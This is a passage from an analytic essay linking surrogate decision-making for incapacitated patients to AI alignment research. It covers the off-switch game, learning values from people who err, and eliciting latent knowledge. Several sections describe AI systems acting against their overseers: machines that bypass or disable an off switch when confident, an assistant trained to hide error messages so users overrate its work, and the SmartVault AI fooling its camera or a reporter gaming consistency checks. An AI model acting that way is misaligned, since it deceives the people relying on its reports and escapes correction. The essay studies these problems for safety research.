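Some critics would object even to a predictor of patients' preferences that was never wrong. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a directive refusing a ventilator gives evidence of her preferences, but she also makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out. Similarly, nobody would count a vote for a citizen who did not cast one, even if a pollster knew exactly how she would have voted.

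*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* distinguishes two ideas of autonomy that doctors may have in mind. If autonomy means that a decision fits the patient's own preferences, an accurate predictor promotes it. If it means that the patient makes the decision, neither a predictor nor a relative who guesses can promote it. An objection to predictors based on this second idea therefore counts against substituted judgment in general. A relative may still have authority that a predictor lacks. A patient who appoints her sister has decided who should decide for her, and that appointment has authority even if the sister predicts her preferences no better than a stranger would.

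Patients could authorise a predictor in the same way. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the model draft a directive while the patient is still well, for the patient to correct and approve. Funer and Hempeler also favour using predictions to prompt people to think about their wishes, though they warn that such tools could nudge people towards particular answers. Someone who signs a long pre-filled form without reading it has given it about as little thought as the tired overseers whom Mitchell and colleagues describe.

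The objection is about who may decide, so it doesn't show that the predicted treatment would be bad for the patient. If the teacher in the coma would have refused the ventilator for good reasons, those reasons apply whether her son learns of them from a signed form or from a model. The form adds her authority, which would hold even if her refusal were foolish.

### Doing the job properly

Many surrogates don't see prediction as their main task. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but the other five would not use one because they went by the patient's best interests. Interviewees commonly said that the surrogate should have the final say. The American Bar Foundation's *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the accuracy studies to the Newlywed Game, a television quiz in which spouses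 guess each other's answers, and argues that a preoccupation with accuracy makes researchers overlook how surrogates actually decide.

Perhaps a surrogate should instead ask what a good guardian would do. People often judge professionals this way. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is doing her job properly, even though the patient wants them. On this view, a decision is good if it meets the norms of the agent's role, and the principal's preferences matter as far as those norms require.

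Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose such a standard for AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A system that does one task for someone should meet the criteria appropriate to that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think this avoids having to find complete and stable preferences in each user, which many people do not have. They also treat human ratings as data from which a model can learn an approximation of standards such as harmlessness, whereas developers often describe training on ratings as recovering a reward function in someone's head. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering ChatGPT update fits this view fairly well, since the company judged the model by its Model Spec as well as by users' ratings.

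A role-based standard could have guided Saikewicz's doctors without anyone inventing preferences for him. It also gives a less capable overseer something to check. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon's reasoning may still be able to find out whether the surgeon explained the risks, asked what she cared about and disclosed that the implant's manufacturer was paying him.

But a surgeon can do all of this and still recommend the wrong operation. His role also requires him to act for the patient's good, so he needs to know what her good is. The norms of a role can also be bad. In the first half of the twentieth century, American doctors sterilised thousands of people in institutions under state laws, and many of their colleagues thought this was good practice. Norms for an AI system far more capable than any doctor would be even harder to get right, because medicine relies on other doctors to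 notice when a colleague's advice is poor, and people may not be able to do that for the AI.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate and agree on the norms it should follow. That would give patients a say in what counts as a good medical assistant. Saikewicz could not have negotiated, and anyone who spoke for him would first have had to decide what was good for him.

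## The off-switch game and learning values from a person who errs

A surrogate has to work out what an incapacitated patient wants from what the patient once said and did. In value learning, AI researchers set machines much the same task, except that the person can usually object to a wrong guess. Value learning assumes that a person has a reward function, which the machine has to infer from their choices, statements or ratings.

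The reward function is then the standard for a good decision, and the person's actions are only evidence of it. A driver who presses the wrong pedal hasn't changed where she wants to go. If a machine follows her every order, it will repeat her mistakes. To correct them, it has to judge when she is making one.

### A game in which one player knows the payoff

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

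Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a version in which a person gives a robot orders and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features,

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ,

where each φ measures a feature of the action and each θ says how much the person cares about that feature. For a robot that fetches coffee, the features might be taste, price and waiting time. The robot can measure all three but doesn't know the weights. If its owner keeps sending it past the nearest café to a better one, it raises its estimate of the weight on taste. With a good estimate, it can choose a café in a town that she has never visited.

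The owner knows her weights only in the sense that they guide her choices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that she can't write her reward function down correctly. If she could, she would give it to the machine.

### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a machine that is unsure what its owner wants would leave the switch alone.

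In the off-switch game, the machine has a plan worth U to the owner. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing her. It can propose the plan and wait for her to either permit it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the overseer always permits good plans and blocks bad ones, the machine never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting. This holds even when the machine is almost certain that its plan is good, for the same reason that free and accurate information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

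People make mistakes, however. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the owner gives the wrong answer at rate e, whichever kind of plan it is. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If it defers, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected value is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

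Deferring is at least as good as acting when p − e ≥ 2p − 1, which simplifies to e ≤ 1 − p. The table applies this condition to an owner who is wrong one time in five.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, e = 0.2 | Highest error rate at which deferring is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

The machine's own chance of being wrong about the plan is 1 − p, so it has reason to defer only to someone who errs no more often than that. At p = 0.6, the owner is the better judge and the machine should wait for her, but at p = 0.9, deferring to the same owner, with the same error rate, does more harm than good. As the machine becomes more certain, this argument for deferring to a less capable human weakens, and a machine that is fully certain would defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell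 and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The toddler is an easy case because everyone agrees that the car's decisions are better than the toddler's. An adult overseeing a far more capable system may be in the toddler's position, with no one able to confirm it.

Their own model of human error is kinder to the owner than a fixed rate. She permits a plan with probability

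1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. She then errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is such that she errs 20% of the time when the plan is worth ±10, she errs only about 6% of the time at ±20, and a machine with p = 0.9 should again defer to her. This is plausible for someone who understands the options. For someone who can't tell a dangerous plan from a safe one, raising the stakes needn't improve her judgement at all.

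### Assumptions behind the result

The calculation assumes that the machine's confidence is accurate. If only 70% of the plans it rates at 0.9 are good, acting is worth 10(1.4 − 1) = 4 on average and deferring to the same owner is worth 10(0.7 − 0.2) = 5. The machine still acts, because it calculates 8 for acting and 7 for deferring.

Milli and colleagues take this worry seriously, although their main theorem supports some disobedience. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. But this robot had a correct model of what people can care about. A robot whose model leaves out something that matters to its owner obeys less than it should. For example, suppose a coffee robot's model includes only taste, price and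 waiting time. If its owner orders it to go to a slow, expensive café with bad coffee because her friend works there, the robot will conclude that she has made a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend models that are too rich over models that are too poor. They want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

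Designers might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the machine's value to its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a machine that is too uncertain defers so readily that it becomes inefficient. In the original game, the owner's decision is the only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were another source, the machine might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

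The game also assumes that the owner can see what she is judging. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that a machine with private information can have an incentive to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both share the same payoff. For example, an owner might see a warning light and reasonably reach for the switch, while the machine has data showing that the light is faulty. Their shared payoff is then higher if she can't reach the switch. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse.

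*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also notes that the payoff in its model may not cover everything the human wants, so designers may prefer a machine that defers even when deferring lowers the payoff. For example, the human may want to remain in charge. This reason for keeping the off switch holds however sure the machine becomes, whereas the argument that the human is the better judge does not. But anyone who relies on it has to accept that deferring will sometimes produce a worse result by every other measure. Accepting this seems right while nobody can check whether a machine's confidence is justified.

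### Values and mistakes

In all these games, the machine already has a model of how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't learn this model from people's behaviour alone, however long it watches them.

They split a person into a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the behaviour whatever the person wanted.

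For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats almost any hand he could have. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, and there are at least two explanations:

- She wants to win money, and judges from the cards that her hand is probably better.
- She wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judges from his confidence that his hand is probably better.

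Her reward functions in the two explanations are negatives of each other. If she wants Bob to win, her call was a mistake because she misjudged the odds.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and does it perfectly. Reversing both parts of the true explanation also adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a chess champion is trying to win is about as simple as the explanation that the champion is trying to lose and always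 picks the worst move for losing.

By contrast, a realistic account of a person is long. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such bias for different people and situations.

Guessing wrong could do great damage. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

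The usual reply is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the champion who is trying to lose. Developers already assume this when they turn users' ratings into a training signal. The assumption is too crude on its own, because people also err repeatedly in the same direction. Someone who breaks every diet would seem to prefer being overweight. Researchers have therefore tried models that begin by assuming that errors are random and then adapt to a person's systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will suffice. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

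Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, as would looking at how she reaches her decision. If she computed the odds from the cards on the table, she was probably playing for money. But relying on her other games assumes that she wants the same thing in them, and examining her reasoning requires knowing which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

The reply is good enough for the poker and coffee examples, but even there a designer has decided what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions because observation can't supply them. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People's judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The assumption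 that people mostly choose what they value is weakest for choices far beyond the principal's competence, where the principal may be choosing almost blindly.

The off-switch problem would return even if a machine could separate someone's values from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if such a machine cared only about serving those values, it would take control away from an irrational person. They note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, so it gives the machine no reason to leave the person in control.

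### Judging from a partial view

A person can also give mistaken feedback because they didn't see what happened, which is a simpler cause than bias. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a machine learns from such a person when it is trained as if they saw everything.

In their main example, an AI assistant has to install graphics software on a user's computer, and the user judges the result from a log. The installation may fail and print an error, but the assistant can add a short command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A user who assumes it never tried will rate that log above one that shows an error, so training will favour hiding errors.

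Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the machine's behaviour raises both its apparent score and the user's average overestimate of how well it did. A suspicious user causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the machine sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on the past week in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but uses the whole hour to show how much work she did.

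They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training on a partial view goes wrong, provided that each course of events always produces the same observations. The argument is short. For any way of behaving,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose no behaviour both looks best to the user and is truly best. Let A be the one that looks best and B the one that is truly best. A looks better than B but is worse, so the left side of the equation, and therefore the right side, is larger for A. Either the user overestimates A more than B, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates A less than B, which is overjustification.

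Hiding errors doesn't require an intention to deceive. In simulations, small learning programs switched between hiding errors and leaving them visible just where the theory predicted, depending on how suspicious the simulated user was and how large the penalty was for hiding an error.

A developer who knew what the user believed on seeing each log could only partly correct for those beliefs. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer can learn from the ratings only the average value the user places on the two cases. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus to hiding errors fits the ratings as well as the true one does. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases. Ordinary training did not find the best behaviour in any of them, and the corrected version found it in three,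 though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

### What the evaluator believed had happened

Their correction requires the probability that the user assigns to every possible course of events, and nobody forms beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these with beliefs about a few features that matter to the person. They start with the simulated robot hand whose evaluators wrongly believed it had grasped a ball. If the developers know what the evaluators believed, they can attribute the approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp, even though no evaluator saw it do so.

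Each outcome has a certain amount of each feature, and the person gives each feature a fixed weight. The true value of an outcome is

G = Σ (amount of the feature) × (weight of the feature),

while the person's rating is

G_obs = Σ (amount the person believes is there) × (weight of the feature).

The weights are the same in both equations, so if developers know the ratings and the beliefs, they can solve the second equation for the weights and put them into the first.

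Lang and Forré give the example of a child rating stories. Suppose that children care only about rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons. The child gives −3 to a story with one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons, 1 to a story with one unit each of non-linear plot and moral lessons, and 0 to a story with one unit each of scariness and moral lessons. She gives 4 to a story with three units of non-linear plot and two of moral lessons. Only one set of weights fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear plots, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. A writer could use these weights to predict how much the child would enjoy a story she has never heard.

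The method fails when the ratings don't depend on how the rater values a feature. In another example, someone rates four pieces of code. One has a security flaw that the rater doesn't notice, and the rater correctly believes that the other three have none, so no rating depends on how the rater feels about security flaws. A reward function that treats flaws as desirable fits the ratings perfectly, and a machine that adopted it would write insecure code.

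Lang and Forré call what remains the "ambiguity". It consists of every difference between reward functions that would leave all the person's ratings unchanged but alter the value of some possible outcome. It vanishes if and only if no change in the weights can do this. That is guaranteed if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the person believed they saw can produce every combination that can actually occur. In the code example, adding one piece with a flaw that the rater notices is enough. The rater can still miss the flaw in the other piece, as long as the developers know that the rater missed it. Outside knowledge can also remove ambiguity. If the child had rated three of the stories but not the scary one, the weight on scariness would be unknown, but a researcher who knew that it is always the exact opposite of the weight on moral lessons could fill it in.

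In practice, nobody can list all of a person's features or describe their beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal concepts of a large AI model, because researchers have already translated some of these into terms people understand. This proposal is preliminary and comes from a theoretical paper, and it requires the AI model to correctly represent both what happened and what the person thought had happened.

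The approach applies to a principal who lacks competence as well as one who lacks information. Someone may care deeply that a mathematical proof is correct but be unable to check it. If they approve a false proof, their approval shows that they value correctness and believed the proof was correct. The approach therefore uses an informed preference standard, treating approval as evidence of what they would prefer if they knew what had happened. But it corrects only their beliefs about the outcome and leaves the weights unchanged. Lang and Forré observe that a model with a single feature called "goodness" could always represent a person's values, but that knowing this model would require already knowing those values. Residents who have never considered how much a neighbourhood's survival should count against its safety may have no fixed weights for the method to recover.

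### Handing over one kind of decision, or all of them

In the off-switch game, a machine decides whether to leave a decision to a person. People face the opposite choice when they consider leaving a decision to a machine. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the person, or principal, should weigh the agent's alignment (how closely its values match hers), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (what options it has). She is usually uncertain about all three.

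A client who hires a financial adviser accepts a small misalignment, because the adviser wants a fee that the client would rather not pay. If the advice is accurate enough, the client still ends up richer. By the same reasoning, a person could sensibly delegate to an AI system whose values differ somewhat from their own.

This reasoning doesn't extend to handing over every decision. Suppose first that the agent shares her values completely. She should be willing to let it make any decision at all only if she totally trusts it, which means that

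E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a gamble to pay at least $100, she must expect at least $100 from it too. One topic on which she would rightly discount the agent's opinion is enough to break the condition.

Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the requirement is stricter still if the agent's values may also differ from hers. Wherever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. A travel agent who cares slightly more about price than she does would pick the same hotel as her for most trips. But they would disagree about some pair of hotels, one slightly more expensive and slightly quieter than the other, and "every decision" includes the choice between those two. It also includes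 choices where the same small difference in values matters far more, such as whether to pay for a private hospital room. If she hands over only hotel bookings, she can weigh the occasional bad night against the money and time she saves.

Limiting the kind of decision an agent makes can also make up for its faulty beliefs. Suppose the principal gives rain a 50% chance and is offered a bet that pays 1 − x dollars if it rains and costs x dollars if it doesn't. Her agent is underconfident, saying 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. At x = 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by choosing for herself, but the agent would accept only when it is going to rain, earning her 25 cents on average. At x = 0.9, the agent always refuses, as she would have done. Whatever x is, she never does worse by delegating these bets. But if she heard the agent say 60%, she would know that rain was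 coming and would want to take the bet at x = 0.9, which the agent would refuse. It is therefore sensible for her to delegate bets of this kind even though she would disagree with some of the agent's choices if she heard its forecasts.

Reach matters because a more capable agent may face different decisions from its principal. In one example, a principal can come across three sealed boxes, and her agent can come across those three and two more. They have the same values and beliefs, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Her boxes have average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, so she leaves the last one shut. The agent's extra boxes have average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to turn up, she expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67 on her own and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 through the agent. She should delegate even if the agent charges a fee of 1.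 But greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate. An AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways that no person can, or may get drawn into high-stakes negotiations that the principal would never have entered.

Like the economists' models of agency, this theory takes the principal's values as given, so it can't help her with decisions where she has no ranking of the options. A principal who delegates every decision also delegates these.

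She also needs some idea of how aligned and accurate the agent is. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn this by trial and error, delegating some decisions, making others herself, and comparing the results. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise. A traveller can compare results over a year of bookings, but a city can't use this method for a decision it makes only once, such as closing its port.

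## The SmartVault and what an evaluator would say with the machine's knowledge

A traveller who lets an agent book her hotel finds out by morning whether the room was quiet, but people who delegate some other decisions can look at the result and still not know what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an invented example of such a decision.

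The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for detecting and stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through the camera, but she can't work out how to operate all the devices together, so an AI system operates them for her.

One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's recent pictures to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People judge a sample of these predicted pictures, and the AI learns to predict their judgements. It then searches for plans whose predicted pictures people would like. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the pictures.

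If a plan stops a thief, the camera shows a diamond on a pedestal. It shows the same thing if a plan lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owner would approve of both plans. She could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they don't want people to be in a permanent arms race with their own AI.

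The predictor can correctly predict a picture that comes from a photograph only if its calculations somehow take the photograph into account. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. This knowledge is latent because it lies in the predictor's internal calculations, while the owner sees only the picture. If she could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the thief got in.

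On this approach, a plan is good if the owner would approve of it knowing what the machine knows about the outcome. This is a modest version of the informed preference standard. Railton's adviser knows everything about Lonnie and reasons perfectly, whereas the owner gains only the machine's knowledge, including any mistakes in it, and otherwise stays as she is. She would use the machine's answers to test whether a plan meets the standard.

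### Two ways to answer the question

Developers could add a reporter to the AI, a part that has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions in words. They would first let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people could tell from the video and the plan what had happened. People would label these easy cases, and the developers would train the reporter to match the labels. They would then hope that it kept answering correctly when the plans became too complicated for people to follow.

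Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine instead has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports whichever of the person's values matches its location. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would believe, and reports that belief.

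In the easy cases, people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and both match every label. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is there. But nobody can label those cases correctly, so the training data doesn't include them.

A human simulator would only repeat the owner's own opinion to her. Her AI would again be searching for plans that she would approve of based on a picture, so she would have returned to the standard of actual approval.

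All this assumes perfect labels. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and mislabel ten because of a good fake. The direct translator correctly reports that the diamond is gone in those ten cases, so it matches only 9,990 labels. The human simulator reproduces the ten mistakes and matches all 10,000. Training rewards matching, so it favours the human simulator. Developers could reduce the problem by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, or by having a second AI point out what people may have missed. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such remedies. They worry more that the two reporters would score equally well in training even if people made no mistakes.

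### A diamond that looks safe

One of their examples quantifies the disagreement between a person and the machine. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. A person can notice this but sees nothing wrong with it. The machine knows that the repeated access can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera's picture. The table shows what the person and the machine would each expect from such a plan, ignoring the small chance that the vault both stops the robber and tampers with the camera.

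| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 1% |
| Chance of a successful defence | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the diamond will look safe | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that it is safe, if it looks safe | 1/50 = 2% | 1/2 = 50% |

The person expects to see an empty pedestal 98% of the time. If she sees a diamond, she gives each of the two explanations about 50%, because she thought them equally unlikely beforehand. The human simulator reports her 50% probability that the diamond is there, while the direct translator reports the machine's 2%. Over 1,000 such plans, the camera would show a diamond about 500 times. The human simulator's answers would lead the owner to expect about 250 diamonds, but she would have about ten.

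She might catch the human simulator by comparing its answers across many plans. It would report tampering in about 25% of them and a safe diamond in about 25%, but both in only 0.5%. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6%. It is odd for a successful defence to make tampering so much less likely, and the direct translator's answers show no such pattern. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers are related in this way. But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass the check while still simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, though they don't consider their argument for this conclusive.

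### Attempts to favour the direct translator

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests proposals by having one side suggest a way to train the reporter and the other describe a possible world where that method would fail. The failure needn't be likely, because the goal is a method that works however the machine thinks.

One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of only three others and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong. Training could also produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would do as well as the direct translator on every case a person could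 set up, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Other AI systems could teach people the missing physics, which would help as long as people could learn as fast as the machine. But training a network to predict how proteins fold might cost a company much less than training one that could also explain the folding to a biologist. People would then lack some of the machine's knowledge, because teaching it to them would cost more than the developers were willing to pay.

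Developers could also favour simpler reporters, since a translator needs only a kind of dictionary and may be simpler than a human simulator, which needs a model of how a person thinks. Whether the translator is simpler depends on how well the machine's concepts match ours. If the machine represents the world as atoms, the dictionary entry for "a person is in the room" will be long, and if it represents the world as the fields that make up atoms, the entry will be longer still. A machine might also forecast events using principles about whole societies that never mention what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about messier mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. The dictionary grows as translation gets harder, but the model of a person stays the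 same size, so with a large enough mismatch, a preference for simplicity favours the simulator.

Favouring reporters that answer quickly can also fail, because a dishonest reporter can be faster than an honest one. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera and decides later whether to steal the diamond. An honest reporter has to wait until the predictor has computed whether he steals it. A dishonest reporter might stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is, so it would answer "safe" once the camera was rigged.

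Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Questions with a clear answer

Christiano and colleagues only ask the reporter to answer questions that already make sense to the person asking, and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They call this narrow elicitation. "Is the diamond in the room?" is usually such a question, even if the thief used technology that nobody could explain to the owner.

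Three of their examples show where the limit lies. In the first, a machine models the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the machine should say yes, although nothing in its model stays the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the machine must not explain that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced the chair piece by piece, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be false to say that nothing has happened to it.

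In the second example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the machine knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the machine should say that miasma was present, because the pattern that people attribute to miasma has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests one by one instead, it should say that there was no miasma. But the idea of miasma is so vague that Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer as proof that a method had failed.

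In the third example, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The reporter doesn't have to determine whether the result counts as a strawberry, which may be unclear, but it must not report that the strawberry came from a plant. The owner can keep asking where each thing came from until she reaches something that existed before the AI did anything strange.

In the discussion of ARC's announcement, Charlie Steiner objected that whether two diamonds count as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so the question can't be separated from human judgement. He accepted an approach that elicits knowledge for judgements people are competent to make, but not one that assumes they are competent until something goes wrong. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could have an unambiguous answer if no observation would let a person discover it. One of the researchers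 replied that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but could describe cases in which the diamond was clearly gone and nothing a person could do would reveal it. The researcher said such cases were enough to show that a method had failed.

Steiner's objection matters little when the diamond is plainly gone. It is stronger for words like "safe" and "free", because people can disagree about whether someone is free even after watching everything that happened to that person.

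### Whether clear answers would be enough

An owner who wants her diamond protected can get by with narrow answers, but the agents in earlier sections had to decide what was good for a person. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for that too. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. For now, the main thing to find out is whether people who look well are living normal lives, have been replaced by actors, or have tiny computers controlling their neurons. These questions will have clear answers in a future that is going well, and if it is no longer clear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The researchers base a definition of an AI's goals on such answers.

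The proposal works best when waiting does little harm and the person can keep learning. Neither was true of Joseph Saikewicz, the man with leukaemia for whom a court had to decide. His doctors could have answered every narrow question about what chemotherapy would do to him, but those answers didn't settle whether he should have it, and he had no wiser future self to ask. The city that must decide whether to close its port could defer to its future residents, but the sea will keep rising while the city waits, and the decision will affect who those residents are.

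Christiano and colleagues themselves raise a different objection. Suppose a man watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. He is healthy throughout, and nobody has lied to him about anything he could have asked about. Narrow answers would reveal nothing wrong, and his later self would judge that things had gone well.

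Their tentative solution relies on such an effect being rare unless someone deliberately causes it. The man could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand he wouldn't have cared which. Nearly all the people he could have become think a life of making paperclips would be bad, so the AI should side with them and protect him from it.

But a majority of possible selves can also be wrong. Suppose that people reason well only in air of roughly the usual composition, and that most other mixtures slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing. Across all the mixtures an AI might consider, the mad selves would outnumber the sane ones. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions like those people are used to. This seems sensible for air, but it is less clear which advertisements, schools or arguments help people to think, and choosing among them again raises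 Carlsmith's question of which procedure of reflection to trust. People could learn from narrow answers that they are alive and that nobody has faked the evidence, which they would need to know before deciding anything else. The rest of the standard depends on which future selves they should defer to.

### Training on verdicts

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system truthful if its answers are correct, and honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. For example, a weather system that has never received a measurement of sunshine may honestly answer "sunny" and be wrong. They prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. This suggests that developers could train a system to be honest by rewarding true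 answers.

The difficulty is that they can reward only what an evaluator takes to be true. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the developers train a system to match her. It may learn to say whether code is correct, or it may learn to say what she would conclude, which makes it what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. They prove two theorems about this:

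- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that scores as well as possible in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among the systems with the best score may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The first theorem makes precise the earlier point about faulty labels. The second is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that training may go wrong. Real training also favours some systems over others that are equally good. For example, neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Nobody knows whether these biases favour honesty in the cases that matter. The theorem covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by examining its internal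 workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share concepts, which sets aside the mismatch that makes translation hard.

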